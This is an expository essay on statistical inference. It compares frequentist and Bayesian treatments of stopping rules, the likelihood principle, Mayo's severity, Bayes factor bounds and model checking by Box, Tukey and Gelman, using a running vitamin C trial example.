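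According to the *likelihood principle*, two results that give proportional likelihoods for the same parameter provide the same evidence about it. Bayesian answers satisfy this principle as long as the prior doesn't depend on the plan, because the constant of proportionality cancels in Bayes's theorem. A reader who starts with even odds on H and expects p to be at most 0.9 reaches a posterior of 0.21 under all three plans. *The Bayesian Way* adds the condition that the stopping rule must not depend on the unknown parameter. If the investigator stopped because a colleague telephoned with the results of a much larger trial, the decision to stop would itself be evidence about vitamin C.

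In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two less controversial principles, *conditionality* and *sufficiency*. To illustrate conditionality, suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to choose between a precise scale and a crude one. If the coin picks the precise scale, the margin of error should be that scale's own, with no allowance for the crude one. Sufficiency implies that results of a single experiment are equivalent if their likelihoods are proportional. For example, the order of the 13 wins is irrelevant if the coin-tossing model is right.

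To combine conditionality and sufficiency, imagine that a coin toss decides whether the vitamin C trial will have a fixed total or continue until both treatments have four wins. By conditionality, the result means the same as it would if the investigator had chosen that plan without a coin. But the coin toss and the trial together form a single experiment, in which the likelihoods for 13 and 4 under the two plans are proportional. By sufficiency, the result therefore means the same under either plan, and by conditionality this must also be true without the coin.

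Whether Birnbaum's proof of the likelihood principle works matters because the principle "nearly" leads to Bayesian inference, in the view of Berger and Robert Wolpert. *Philosophical foundations of statistics* (2026) reports their reason, which is that no other approach really satisfies the principle. Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, describes a 2014 dispute about the proof. Mayo offered results that violate the likelihood principle but respect sufficiency and Cox's version of conditionality. Dawid replied that Cox's version is a different principle from Birnbaum's. Cox's tells statisticians to base their calculations on the experiment they actually performed, whereas Birnbaum's declares two pieces of evidence equivalent. Dawid seems right that the theorem survives, but a frequentist can then accept Cox's principle and reject Birnbaum's. Cox and Mayo had already called it a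 "false dilemma" to say that frequentists must either ignore which scale the coin toss selected or give up error rates, in a passage that Mayo reprints in *Don't Birnbaumize that Experiment my Friend*.

Vos objects to the principle itself because the two plans involve different families of distributions. He compares treating their likelihoods as equivalent to treating fifty Canadian dollars as fifty US dollars because the numbers match. The comparison does not entirely fit the vitamin C example. Under both plans, p is the proportion of pairs in which vitamin C would do better, and the investigator wants to know that proportion whichever plan was used.

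### Other choices inside a test

An investigator has to settle more than the stopping plan. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist Statistics as a Theory of Inductive Inference*, defend significance tests but acknowledge how much judgement the tests require.

The null hypothesis can serve different purposes. Physical theory implies that the fields around power lines carry too little energy to break molecular bonds, so a researcher who exposes mice to such fields can take seriously the hypothesis that they have exactly no effect on cancer rates. But hardly anyone expects a new drug to be exactly as good as an old one. There the null hypothesis is just the border between "better" and "worse", and the researcher uses a small p-value to infer which side the new drug is on.

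The investigator also chooses a *test statistic*, the number that measures how far the data depart from the null hypothesis. The vitamin C test uses the number of wins. Suppose vitamin C had won the first eight pairs of a 16-pair trial and the placebo had won the next eight. Eight wins is the number expected under H, so the p-value would be 1. A test that counted how often the winner changed from one pair to the next would find one change, where about seven or eight are expected under H, and give a p-value of 0.0005. Each test is good at detecting one kind of departure but would usually miss another.

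Another choice is whether to count extreme results in one direction or both. Mayo and Cox treat doubling the p-value to cover both directions as a correction, because an investigator who would have announced a success for either treatment had two chances to be wrong.

A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. If vitamin C really wins in 70% of pairs, a 17-pair trial has a 39% chance of reaching the 0.05 level, which takes 13 wins, but only an 8% chance of reaching the 0.01 level, which takes 15. The right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be.

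Finally, someone has to decide which imagined repetitions the error rate refers to. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests on treatments that do nothing has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. If the report mentions only the smallest p-value, Mayo and Cox would treat all 20 tests as one procedure and correct it. But they would not make this correction when police search a DNA database for the source of blood at a crime scene because, like the prosecution in Dawid's murder puzzle, they hold that clearing other people strengthens the case against the person who matches. Both the researcher and the police picked one result out of many, so deciding whether to correct for the search requires understanding the problem, not just applying a rule about searching.

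### What repeated looks do to a test

Frequentists have a strong reason to care about the stopping plan, because it changes how often a test misleads people. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher tests the accumulating data at regular intervals, planning to stop and announce an effect as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. In 1969 Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated how often this researcher would announce an effect. Lakens's *Sequential Analysis* gives their figures for 5, 100 and 1,000 looks, and lecture slides by Zhang give the others.

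| Number of looks | Probability of a false announcement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 0.193 |
| 100 | 0.374 |
| 1,000 | 0.530 |
| No limit | 1.000 |

Five tests on separate data would give a false alarm with probability 0.23. The figure for five looks at accumulating data is lower because each look reuses the earlier data. But if a researcher keeps testing without limit as data arrive, the test statistic will eventually cross any fixed threshold, so the researcher is certain to find a "significant" effect of a useless treatment.

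Berger and Berry's two-stage plan involves two looks at the data, and its p-value of 0.085 is close to the 0.083 in the table. This p-value is the proportion of trials in which the plan would lead the investigator to announce an effect if vitamin C had none, so a frequentist can say that it has little to do with the investigator's private thoughts.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, found that most cancer trials had no predetermined stopping rule, although researchers typically analysed the results every four to six months. A five-year trial analysed every six months has ten looks, and if the researchers would stop at any p-value below 0.05, the false-alarm rate is about 19%. Frequentists can allow for this without banning early looks. In 1974 Klim McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks brings the overall rate back to 5% (recounted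 in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). McPherson stressed that the protocol should state the number and timing of the looks in advance.

Ignoring the stopping rule also has a drawback. An analyst who wants a single answer that is safe under every possible rule has to report the most cautious one. For the three vitamin C plans, that would mean reporting 0.085 even if the investigator had really planned 17 pairs. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) argues generally that anyone who is confident about the stopping rule doesn't need to be this cautious.

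### Mayo on "dirty hands"

All these choices invite what Mayo calls the "dirty hands" argument. Mayo (2018), in *Excursion 4 Objectivity and Auditing*, sets it out in four steps:

1. People use judgement when they specify experiments, tests and models.
2. They have some freedom in this, and their beliefs and aims may influence what they choose, so the choices are "subjective".
3. Whether data count as evidence for a hypothesis depends on these choices.
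4. Statistical inferences are therefore always subjective, at least in part.

Mayo grants that people make the choices. But one can put "somebody judges that" in front of any sentence, so saying so does not help to separate well-tested claims from badly tested ones. In Mayo's view, the mistake is to assume that nobody can work out how a choice affected the conclusion.

Suppose a company tests a product for a harmful side effect in a trial too small to detect it. The company may have hoped to find nothing, lacked the money for a larger trial, or left the decision to a careless official. A critic doesn't need to know the reason to calculate how often a trial of that size would miss a risk of a given size. The same kind of calculation shows that 17 pairs would miss a 70% success rate for vitamin C about 61% of the time.

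Mayo compares these choices with units of measurement. Americans weigh themselves in pounds by convention, but the number on the scale still depends on how much the person weighs. Cox and Mayo describe objective science as trying to find out what is the case "independently of our beliefs, biases and interests", using methods that control error. Mayo asks that a method be relevant to the question, that it seldom lead researchers to declare a problem solved when it isn't, and that it help them find out what went wrong when it fails. A fully automated analysis could still fail to meet these requirements.

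This kind of objectivity differs from following a fixed rule and is more useful, but it depends on critics having the facts. Mayo wants researchers to report stopping rules, discarded outcomes and changes of variable because critics need them to audit the error rates. Critics could not do this in Berger and Berry's example, where the investigator dies without revealing the plan.

### Severity

Mayo's standard for evidence is *severity*. A claim has passed a severe test if the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Mayo (2024) contrasts this standard with two others. One requires a claim to be probable, and the other requires it to come from a method that rarely errs in the long run.

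Mayo and Cox explain the difference with an example about body weight. If several well-calibrated scales all show almost no change in someone's weight, that is good evidence that it has hardly changed. The reason to believe this about the particular person is that these scales would have registered a real change, not that people who reason this way will rarely be wrong in the long run, though this is also true.

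With 17 pairs, we assess the claim that p is above 0.6 after 13 wins by finding the probability of fewer than 13 wins if p were exactly 0.6. We assess the claim that p is below 0.8 after, say, 10 wins by finding the probability of more than 10 wins if p were 0.8.

| Result | Claim | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 13 wins in 17 | p is above 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 13 wins in 17 | p is above 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 13 wins in 17 | p is above 0.7 | 0.61 |
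| 10 wins in 17 | p is below 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 10 wins in 17 | p is below 0.7 | 0.78 |
| 10 wins in 17 | p is below 0.8 | 0.96 |

Thirteen wins are good evidence that vitamin C does some good but poor evidence that it wins in more than 70% of pairs. Ten wins would rule out only a large benefit, though a careless reader might conclude that vitamin C does nothing because the result would not be statistically significant. If vitamin C's true chance of winning a pair were 0.6, a trial of this size would produce 10 wins or fewer more often than not.

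These calculations answer two common complaints about significance tests, that a small p-value does not show how large an effect is and that a large one does not show there is no effect. They do not solve the stopping problem, because every figure in the table assumes a plan of 17 pairs. Mayo sees this dependence on the plan as a merit, noting that optional stopping can violate Cox's requirement that a method should not mislead most of the time in hypothetical repetitions (Mayo, 2023).

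Severity is also easy to misread as a posterior probability. Mayo (2013) insists that it is not one, so a severity of 0.98 does not mean there is a 98% probability that vitamin C works.

Gelman thought that Mayo's defence, if it works, should also cover priors. In the comments on Mayo's *Objective/subjective, dirty hands and all that*, he wrote that priors are objective in the same sense as likelihoods, because both rest on a mixture of scientific judgement, convention and hard data. Mayo's 2018 reply to this kind of argument separates what someone is measuring from whether others can check it. A subjective Bayesian's probability measures strength of belief, and Mayo quotes the statistician Egon Pearson, who could not see how anyone would test his own guesses at such numbers by experiment. This objection is fair against a prior that only reports an opinion, but weaker against one that predicts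 data, such as the priors that the therapeutic touch results could rank.

### How often a Bayes factor misleads

Bayesians can also answer the charge about repeated looks with a guarantee of their own. Let B be the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis H, or P(data | rival) / P(data | H). If H is true, the average value of B over all the ways the trial could end is

Σ P(data | H) × P(data | rival) / P(data | H) = Σ P(data | rival) = 1

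This holds whatever rule the researcher uses to stop, provided that the trial has to end eventually. A quantity that is never negative and has an average of 1 can be 20 or more at most one time in 20. Now let the rule be "stop as soon as B reaches 20". The researcher will succeed at most 5% of the time if H is true, even after looking at the data after every single observation. In general,

P(B ever reaches 1/α, if H is true) ≤ α

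Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) prove this in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* and trace the observation to a 1963 paper by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage. With p-values, by contrast, a researcher who keeps testing at the 0.05 level without limit is certain to get a false alarm eventually. The same bound also shows how weak the vitamin C evidence is. The Bayes factor there is at most about 3.7 for the priors that Berger and Berry considered, and under the bound a researcher who keeps collecting data could reach 3.7 up to 27% of the time when vitamin C does nothing.

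Edwards and colleagues concluded that "it is entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven". Hendriksen and colleagues think this goes too far, because the guarantee has conditions. The null hypothesis must completely specify the probabilities of the data, as "p is exactly ½" does. If it contains other unknowns, the bound on the false-alarm rate generally holds only on average over their prior, and the rate may exceed the bound for some of their values. One exception is the standard Bayesian test of whether a normal distribution's mean is zero, which keeps its guarantee for every value of the unknown standard deviation if the researcher uses a particular prior for it. Even then, the researcher may stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20 but not when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20, because that sum depends on the units.

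The prior must also be fixed in advance and must not depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys's rule breaks this condition, as Lindley's objection showed, and so do some popular default priors for fitting lines to data. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe a researcher who plans a fertilizer experiment with 40 pots, then looks at the results after 23. One of these default priors depends on the amounts of fertilizer in the pots, so it is unclear whether to use the prior for 23 pots or for 40.

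De Heide and Grünwald examined another Bayesian defence of optional stopping. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder had simulated thousands of experiments, stopping each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds of, say, 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis had produced the data about 3.5 times as often as its rival, so the odds were accurate despite the optional stopping. But Rouder had drawn the true effects at random from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald instead tried a standard default prior with a fixed effect, a fertilizer that made wheat grow to 1.3 metres rather than 1. The odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and much further off with optional stopping, and when an experiment stopped early its odds were too high on average.

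A subjective Bayesian could reply that the simulation used an effect to which the prior gives no special weight, so it proves little about odds that average over the whole prior. This reply works for someone who believes the prior, but few people who use default priors do. When De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who were willing to use Jeffreys's prior for a coin whether they would accept a bet that was favourable under that prior, most said no. They would have won 11 cents if the coin's probability of heads was within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and paid a dollar if it was within 0.01 of ½.

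### What remains in dispute

Berger and Berry acknowledge that Bayesian and frequentist methods often give similar answers unless the hypothesis is precise or the data accumulate in stages. After 13 wins in 17, a Bayesian who spreads the prior evenly over all values of p, with no extra probability on ½, finds a 98% probability that p is above 0.5. The severity of that claim is also 0.98, although the two numbers mean different things. The Bayesian posterior of 0.21 for H arises only because Berger and Berry give extra prior probability to vitamin C having exactly no effect.

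The same even prior causes a problem when the researcher can choose when to stop collecting data. For the mean of a normal distribution, it gives a 95% Bayesian interval identical to the usual confidence interval. A researcher who collects data until this interval excludes zero will therefore succeed eventually, even if the true mean is zero. The Bayesian will then report a probability of at least 97.5% that the mean has a particular sign. A frequentist would say this method is bound to mislead. A Bayesian can answer that the even prior gave no probability to the mean being exactly zero, and that anyone who thought this a real possibility should have given it some. The bound on the Bayes factor would then apply. This answer is consistent, but the bound only helps people who gave zero some probability before they started.

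Frequentists have their own difficulty with plans that nobody carried out. When a trial protocol states the stopping rule publicly, Berger and Berry can no longer object that the p-value depends on the researcher's private intentions. They can still ask why 27 pairs that were planned but never treated should weaken the evidence from the 17 treated pairs. A drug regulator has a good answer, which is that the two-stage plan produces more false positives. If companies use it at the 0.05 level for each look, 8.5% of their trials of useless drugs will end in a significant result, half of them in the drug's favour. With a single look the figure would be 4.9%, so the regulator should set a stricter threshold for the two-stage plan.

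A doctor who has only this trial to go on is in a different position. Mayo and Cox would say that the plan also affects how well this particular trial could expose a mistake, just as a scale's accuracy affects a single weighing. That comparison is less convincing here, because the investigator would have treated the same 17 pairs in the same way under either plan. Someone who accepts the likelihood principle will tell the doctor to ignore the plan, while someone who judges evidence by the reliability of the procedure will say to take it into account. No further data from the trial could settle which of them is right.

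## Provisional models and provisional conclusions: Box, Fisher and Tukey

Two doctors can disagree about what 13 wins in 17 pairs mean, but they still have to advise patients with colds. One of them might suggest vitamin C today and change the advice when a larger trial appears, without ever claiming to know that it works. Statisticians often call their results provisional, meaning that they accept them for now and may revise them later. Here the doctor could revise the *model*, which treats the pairs as tosses of a lopsided coin; the *conclusion* that vitamin C relieves colds; or the *action* of recommending it. These need not change together. If the price of vitamin C rose tenfold, the doctor might stop recommending it without changing their mind about whether it works.

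### Conclusions and decisions

Tukey separated conclusions from actions in an after-dinner talk in 1955, which he published in 1960. He worried that people were trying to bring all of statistics under decision theory, the mathematics of choosing the action with the best expected results. Daniël Lakens summarizes the talk in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (2022). Tukey used "decide" to mean "act for the present as if" something were true. People can do this with very weak evidence, or none, because they have to do something. Lakens gives the example of someone who buys a train ticket for a holiday in three months and also buys life insurance in case they die tomorrow. The purchases rest on incompatible assumptions, but both are sensible.

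For Tukey, a conclusion is a statement that scientists accept "unless and until unusually strong evidence to the contrary arises". They should reach it without considering what would follow from acting on it, and they add it to a body of knowledge that others can build on. The philosopher Dacey (1978), in *A Theory of Conclusions*, turned this into a formal theory with one rule for accepting statements and another for removing them. Both rules require unusually strong evidence, so the theory has a deliberate conservative bias. Tukey's conclusions are therefore provisional, but much harder to change than decisions.

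The vitamin C trial could justify a decision but hardly a conclusion. Vitamin C is cheap and fairly harmless, so a doctor might reasonably suggest it based on 13 wins in 17. But the result is at most mild evidence against the null hypothesis, so a textbook should not yet state that vitamin C works.

Tukey wanted conclusions mainly for a social reason. Scientists can no longer meet in one room and weigh all the evidence together, as the early members of the Royal Society more or less could, so they need short statements they can pass on without also sending all the data and every possible user's costs.

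The distinction is hard to apply when research builds on earlier research. Lakens points out that scientists often have to *decide* to rely on a finding not yet established well enough to count as a conclusion, because otherwise they could not plan the next experiment. Justin Esarey, in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We’re Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, finds the two categories clear as descriptions but can't see how to distinguish them when choosing a method. Requiring unusually strong evidence to overturn a conclusion also keeps false conclusions in place longer, and Lakens notes that researchers have since rejected more published conclusions than the reported error rates would suggest.

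Ronald Fisher had made a similar complaint about decisions in 1955. In the summary of his paper, reprinted in *R.A. Fisher* (2018), he objected to treating significance tests as an "acceptance procedure", like a factory's rule for passing or rejecting a batch of goods. The factory has to ship the batch or not, and can't take it back once customers have used it. A scientist who gets a significant result only forms an opinion, which later experiments may confirm or revise. Fisher's targets were Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, and Jerzy Neyman, who had developed a rival theory of tests with Egon Pearson. Neyman replied that a purely probabilistic theory of tests has to consider alternative hypotheses and both kinds of error. Pearson said that Fisher had blamed the wrong man, since the original "heresy" was Pearson's own.

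Fisher put little weight on a single significant result. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) quotes a 1929 passage in which he called the 5% level "arbitrary, but convenient" and wrote that a test "only tells" the investigator "what to ignore". Investigators could ignore experiments that failed to reach significance, but could claim to have demonstrated something only if they knew how to run an experiment that would rarely fail to show it. By that standard, the vitamin C investigator has a reason to run another trial.

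### What Box meant by "all models are wrong"

Fisher and Tukey were mostly concerned with conclusions, while George Box, a British statistician who had worked in the chemical industry, was more interested in the provisional models behind them. His best-known remark is that all models are wrong, and people often quote it to excuse a bad model or to dismiss statistics altogether.

In his 1976 paper *Science and Statistics*, Box wrote that nature has never produced an exactly normal distribution or an exactly straight line, but that scientists who assume them can often get results close enough to be useful. Since every model is wrong somewhere, he argued, making it more elaborate will not make it correct. He wrote that "it is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad," meaning that scientists should look for the errors that matter.

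Box (1979) added the words "but some are useful" three years later, in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*. His example was the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and it reflects a physical picture of how molecules behave. Box thought it pointless to ask whether such a model is true, and more sensible to ask whether it is illuminating and useful.

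This is why he saw research as a cycle. A scientist proposes a model, fits it to data, and looks for ways the data depart from it. These departures suggest a better model or a new experiment, and the scientist starts again.

Mayo describes a good example in *More Auditing* (2018). Neyman wanted to model the number of insect larvae in each plot of a field. He began with the *Poisson distribution*, which would be suitable if each larva arrived independently of the others, but the counts fit it badly. Dr Beall, an expert on the larvae, explained that moths lay their eggs in batches and the young larvae crawl slowly, so a larva's siblings are probably nearby. Neyman then worked out a new distribution that allowed for clusters. He knew this was not exactly right either, but it explained why his first attempt had failed and was good enough for the pest-control problem.

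Box accepted that the cycle involves personal judgement. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) imagines ten competent teams working separately on one problem, each choosing different variables, scales and starting points. He thought it perfectly possible that they would all reach similar conclusions, because each team would learn from its own mistakes and collect new data. He estimated that about 95% of the experimental effort goes into this exploration and perhaps the last 5% into showing others that the result is right. He asked "why should we fuss over subjective probability?" when nobody can avoid "heroic subjective choices" along the way.

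Box's argument depends on being able to collect more data. As a rough rule, he advised spending no more than a quarter of the budget on the first experiment, since that is when the experimenters know least. A statistician who has only one data set and cannot collect more can criticize the model but may be unable to tell which correction is right.

### Estimation and criticism

The cycle includes two kinds of inference, which Box called *estimation* and *criticism*. In estimation, the analyst temporarily assumes that the model is adequate and uses the data to infer its unknown parameters. In criticism, the analyst asks whether the model could plausibly have produced the data. Box thought that Bayes's theorem was right for estimation but that criticism needed frequentist reasoning, also called *sampling theory*, because criticism compares the data with other data that might have occurred.

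He based this division of labour on a piece of algebra. Let A stand for all the assumptions an analyst is currently making, including the prior. Let θ be the unknown parameters and y any data the study might produce. For Box, the model is the joint distribution of y and θ, and it splits into two factors:

p(y, θ | A) = p(θ | y, A) × p(y | A)

The first factor is the posterior, which the analyst uses for estimation. The second is the *predictive distribution*,

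p(y | A) = ∫ p(y | θ, A) p(θ | A) dθ

which gives the probability of each possible result, averaged over the prior. The analyst can calculate it before the study begins. Afterwards, Box's *predictive check* adds up the probabilities of all results that were no more probable than the one observed:

check = Pr{ p(y | A) ≤ p(observed y | A) }

A very small value suggests that something in the model is wrong. The check works like a p-value whose null hypothesis is the whole model, including the prior.

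Box illustrated the check with ten trials that could each succeed or fail. The prior for the success rate averages 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials. Three successes would have a predictive probability of 0.17, which gives no reason for concern. Eight successes would give a check of 0.0013. A Bayesian who skipped the check and went straight to the posterior would then get an average success rate of 0.4, with no warning that the prior, which suggested 0.2, conflicted with the trials, which suggested 0.8.

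The same check on the 13 wins for vitamin C gives very different answers for different priors.

| Prior for p, the chance that vitamin C wins a pair | Predictive probability of 13 wins | Predictive check |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly ½ | 0.018 | 0.049 |
| Spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.026 | 0.075 |
| Spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.45 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.056 | 1 |

If the prior puts all its probability on ½, the check is the ordinary significance test, and the first row reproduces the p-value of 0.049. Box considered this the most satisfactory justification for such tests. A reader who used the prior in the second row, believing that vitamin C could be marginally useful at best, gets a mild warning that this belief may have been too pessimistic.

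No count could have produced a warning in the last row. With a prior spread evenly from 0 to 1, every count from 0 to 17 has the same predictive probability, 1/18, so even 17 wins out of 17 would give a check of 1. An analyst who chooses this prior to avoid committing to anything therefore cannot learn from the count that the prior was wrong.

Box's check also depends on the stopping rule. If the plan is to continue until each treatment has won four pairs, long trials are the surprising results. With the even prior from 0 to 1, all 17 possible counts after 16 pairs are equally probable, and in eight of them one treatment has three wins or fewer. The probability that the trial lasts 17 pairs or more is therefore 8/17, so the check is 0.47 instead of 1.

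Box accepted this. He thought analysts should follow the likelihood principle, and so ignore the plan for collecting data, when they estimate with a model they take for granted, but not when they criticize the model. Mayo asks why the plan should matter for criticism but not for estimation. A researcher who collects data until an effect appears can mislead people about the effect even if the model is adequate. Mayo's question is fair, and splitting the formula does not answer it. An analyst still needs a separate reason to prefer Bayesian estimation, such as the arguments from coherence.

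### What the order of the wins could show

The number of wins is only one feature of the trial. Suppose vitamin C won the first 13 pairs and the placebo won the last four. Most people would suspect that something had changed after the 13th pair, such as the batch of tablets or the person recording the symptoms.

The coin-tossing model makes the pairs exchangeable, so given that there were 13 wins, it makes all 2,380 ways of ordering them equally probable. This is true whatever the prior for p. Only two of these arrangements have a single change of winner: all the wins followed by all the losses, and all the losses followed by all the wins. The probability of an order this extreme is therefore

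2 / 2380 = 0.0008

This is strong evidence against the model, although the count on its own gave none.

But somebody had to think of counting changes of winner. Applying Box's formula to the complete sequence would not have helped, because every arrangement of 13 wins has the same predictive probability as the suspicious one. Box therefore let the analyst choose a *checking function*, a feature of the data that would look odd if the model failed in a particular way. An analyst worried about staff changes might count changes of winner. One who suspected that the recorder noticed relief better in the morning would need the time of each assessment, and could not check this if nobody had written the times down.

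Analysts also choose a significance level, but Box wanted them to treat the check as a rough way of telling a signal from noise rather than as a formal test with a fixed threshold. He thought a graph was often better. He also knew that people can find a pattern in almost any data, so he wanted at least a rough idea of how often such a pattern would appear by chance.

### The objection that checking is incoherent

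A strict subjective Bayesian objects to checking a prior and then replacing it, because the prior and the likelihood already determined what to believe after any result. Someone who wants a different prior after eight successes in ten trials should have allowed for that possibility at the start. Lindley held that inference rests on probability alone, so on his view a later significance test cannot overrule the posterior.

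The objection also matters in practice. Suppose that Box's analyst sees eight successes in ten trials, discards the prior centred on 0.2, and adopts an equally confident one centred on 0.8. Bayes's theorem then gives a posterior as precise as if it came from 30 trials with a success rate of 0.8. Only ten trials took place. The new prior is equivalent to the other 20, and the analyst chose it to match the data. The analyst has therefore used the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it.

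In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) reply to the more general claim that checks have no place in Bayesian statistics. They quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who wrote that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". He argued that the prior should cover every probability distribution the analyst is willing to consider, and that anyone willing to consider another should add it and recalculate the posterior.

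Gelman and Shalizi think nobody can do this, because however many models people write down, they can always think of others later. Reserving some probability for "none of the above" runs into the difficulty Cox raised with Lindley, since nobody can calculate how well something so indefinite fits the data.

Box had illustrated the danger with three models whose posterior probabilities are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If there is a fourth model that nobody has considered, and it is a thousand times as probable, given the data, as the other three together, the third model's probability falls to about 0.001. The original calculation had shown only that the third model was the best of the three. A check might have revealed that this model fitted badly and perhaps suggested the fourth.

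More data do not necessarily help when none of the models being considered is true. Gelman and Shalizi explain that the posterior then usually concentrates on the available model closest to the real distribution of the data, in a sense that depends on the likelihood. That model may answer the scientist's question well or very badly. They also point out that scientists can know a theory has problems without having a better one. Physicists around 1900 knew from the orbit of Mercury and several other puzzles that something was wrong with classical physics, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

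Gelman and Shalizi's most direct answer is that a prior need not be anyone's belief. Most statisticians think their models are false, so they give probability 0 to the truth lying anywhere in the model, and a prior that adds up to 1 can't represent what they believe. Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as one more assumption, which they can test along with the others. It is there partly to stop estimates from reacting too much to noise. They had met Bayesians who refused to check their models because they considered the models subjective by definition.

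This is a good answer, but if the prior is just a useful assumption, the Dutch book argument no longer explains why anyone should adopt the posterior as their own degree of belief. The posterior of 0.21 for the hypothesis that vitamin C does nothing becomes a statement about what would follow if the model were adequate, which seems to be how most applied statisticians already read such numbers. The answer also does not justify inventing a prior worth 20 trials after seeing the result. A check can show that the old prior was bad, but the new one still needs other support, ideally from fresh data.

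Some doubts are easy to include in advance, and for these the strict Bayesian's advice works well. Box noted that the usual assumptions give zero probability to a bungled experimental run. He and Steven Bailey instead allowed a small probability that each observation was bad, and reanalysed two experiments of the same design. A probability of only 0.005 was enough to change the estimates a great deal in the experiment that seemed to contain one or two bad values, but made almost no difference in the one that seemed to contain none. The larger model reduced the influence of a bad value, which still stood out against the predictive distribution, so the experimenters could find out what had happened.

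### Posterior predictive checks

Box's check compares the data with what the model predicted beforehand. Gelman and Shalizi prefer *posterior predictive checks*, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1984. The analyst first fits the model, then uses it to simulate new data sets of the same size, and looks for ways in which the real data differ from them. The simulated data, y_rep, come from the distribution

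p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

which averages over the posterior where Box averaged over the prior. If T is the feature of interest, with large values indicating a poor fit, the analyst can also calculate a p-value:

Pr( T(y_rep) > T(y) | y )

Gelman and Shalizi generally find graphs more useful than this number. In a study of American elections that they describe, Gelman and his colleagues began with a model in which richer people were more likely to vote Republican by the same amount in every state, although some states were more Republican overall. Graphs of survey responses beside the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they wanted to look at ethnic groups as well.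 The improved model did not fit, so they expanded it again, and they never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

Critics say that such a check is too easy to pass because it uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test whether the fitted model resembles the data.

The effect can be large. In Box's example, eight or more successes in ten trials had a probability of 0.0013 under the original prior. After the model is fitted to the eight observed successes, the probability of eight or more in ten new trials is about 0.026, which is 20 times as large because the posterior has moved towards the data. For the vitamin C trial, with an even prior from 0 to 1, the fitted model gives a probability of 0.54 for 13 or more wins in 17 new pairs. If vitamin C had won all 17 pairs, the probability of winning all 17 again would be 0.51.

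Gelman does not consider this a problem. In *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), he replies that a check has little power when it tests a feature that the model fits more or less automatically. The coin-tossing model has one adjustable number, p, and with an even prior the analyst sets it almost entirely from the count. The model therefore reproduces the count, and the sensible response is to check a different feature.

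This works for the vitamin C count, but less well for Box's example, where the prior was wrong and the posterior check partly hid the error. One remedy is to work out how often the check would give such a low value if the model were right. In Box's example, a value of 0.026 or less occurs only with eight or more successes, which has a probability of 0.0013 under the original model. Reading 0.026 as an ordinary p-value therefore understates the evidence against the model. Statisticians disagree about whether to recalibrate these checks, change them or go back to something like Box's version. Gelman and Shalizi observe that all sides agree that an analyst can reject a Bayesian model without having another one ready.

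The choice of feature still matters as much as the kind of check. For the trial in which all 13 wins came first, a posterior predictive check on the number of changes of winner gives about 0.04, much higher than the 0.0008 found by rearranging the 13 wins. This is mostly because the fitted model sometimes simulates 17 wins in a row, so the winner never changes. An analyst interested in the order should compare the data only with sequences that have the same number of wins.

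### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

Textbooks usually separate exploratory analysis, in which researchers plot the data and look for anything interesting, from confirmatory analysis, in which they test a definite hypothesis. Gelman argues in *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* that both compare the data with a model's predictions. Exploratory analysis does this with pictures and often leaves the model unstated, while confirmatory analysis uses numbers and states the model.

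He complains that many analysts make a few plots, run their main analysis and then stop. They would learn more by plotting the data again after fitting the model, because they could then compare the data with the model. Gelman found this out in 1990 while finishing his doctoral thesis, when he realized that the model he had worked on for two years did not fit his data.

Gelman and the political scientist Gary King used such a plot to study how redrawing electoral districts affected one party's advantage over the other in American state legislatures. They began with the usual model, which assumed that redistricting shifted this advantage by the same amount everywhere. The plot showed that the advantage before an election predicted the advantage afterwards much better in states that had kept their old districts than in states that had redrawn them. Redistricting mainly reduced the advantage,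 whichever party had held it. The original model could not have shown this, because it only allowed for a shift towards one party.

A reader of Gelman's post objected that people can plot pairs of numbers and notice a straight line or a wave without having a model in mind. This is consistent with Gelman's account if they unconsciously expected a shapeless scatter. Another reader thought the real difference between exploration and confirmation was their purpose, since exploration looks for patterns and confirmation measures how strongly people should believe in them.

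That second objection is partly right, because the value of a check depends on when the analyst chooses it. If the vitamin C investigator planned before the trial to count changes of winner, 0.0008 is the right probability for an order as extreme as all the wins followed by all the losses. But perhaps the investigator noticed the pattern afterwards, and would have been just as struck by wins that alternated in some regular way, or by losses that fell only on Mondays. With 50 such patterns, each as rare as this one, the chance of finding at least one could be as high as 50 × 0.0008, or about 4%. Nobody can calculate the correct figure, because the number of patterns that would have struck the investigator is unknown.

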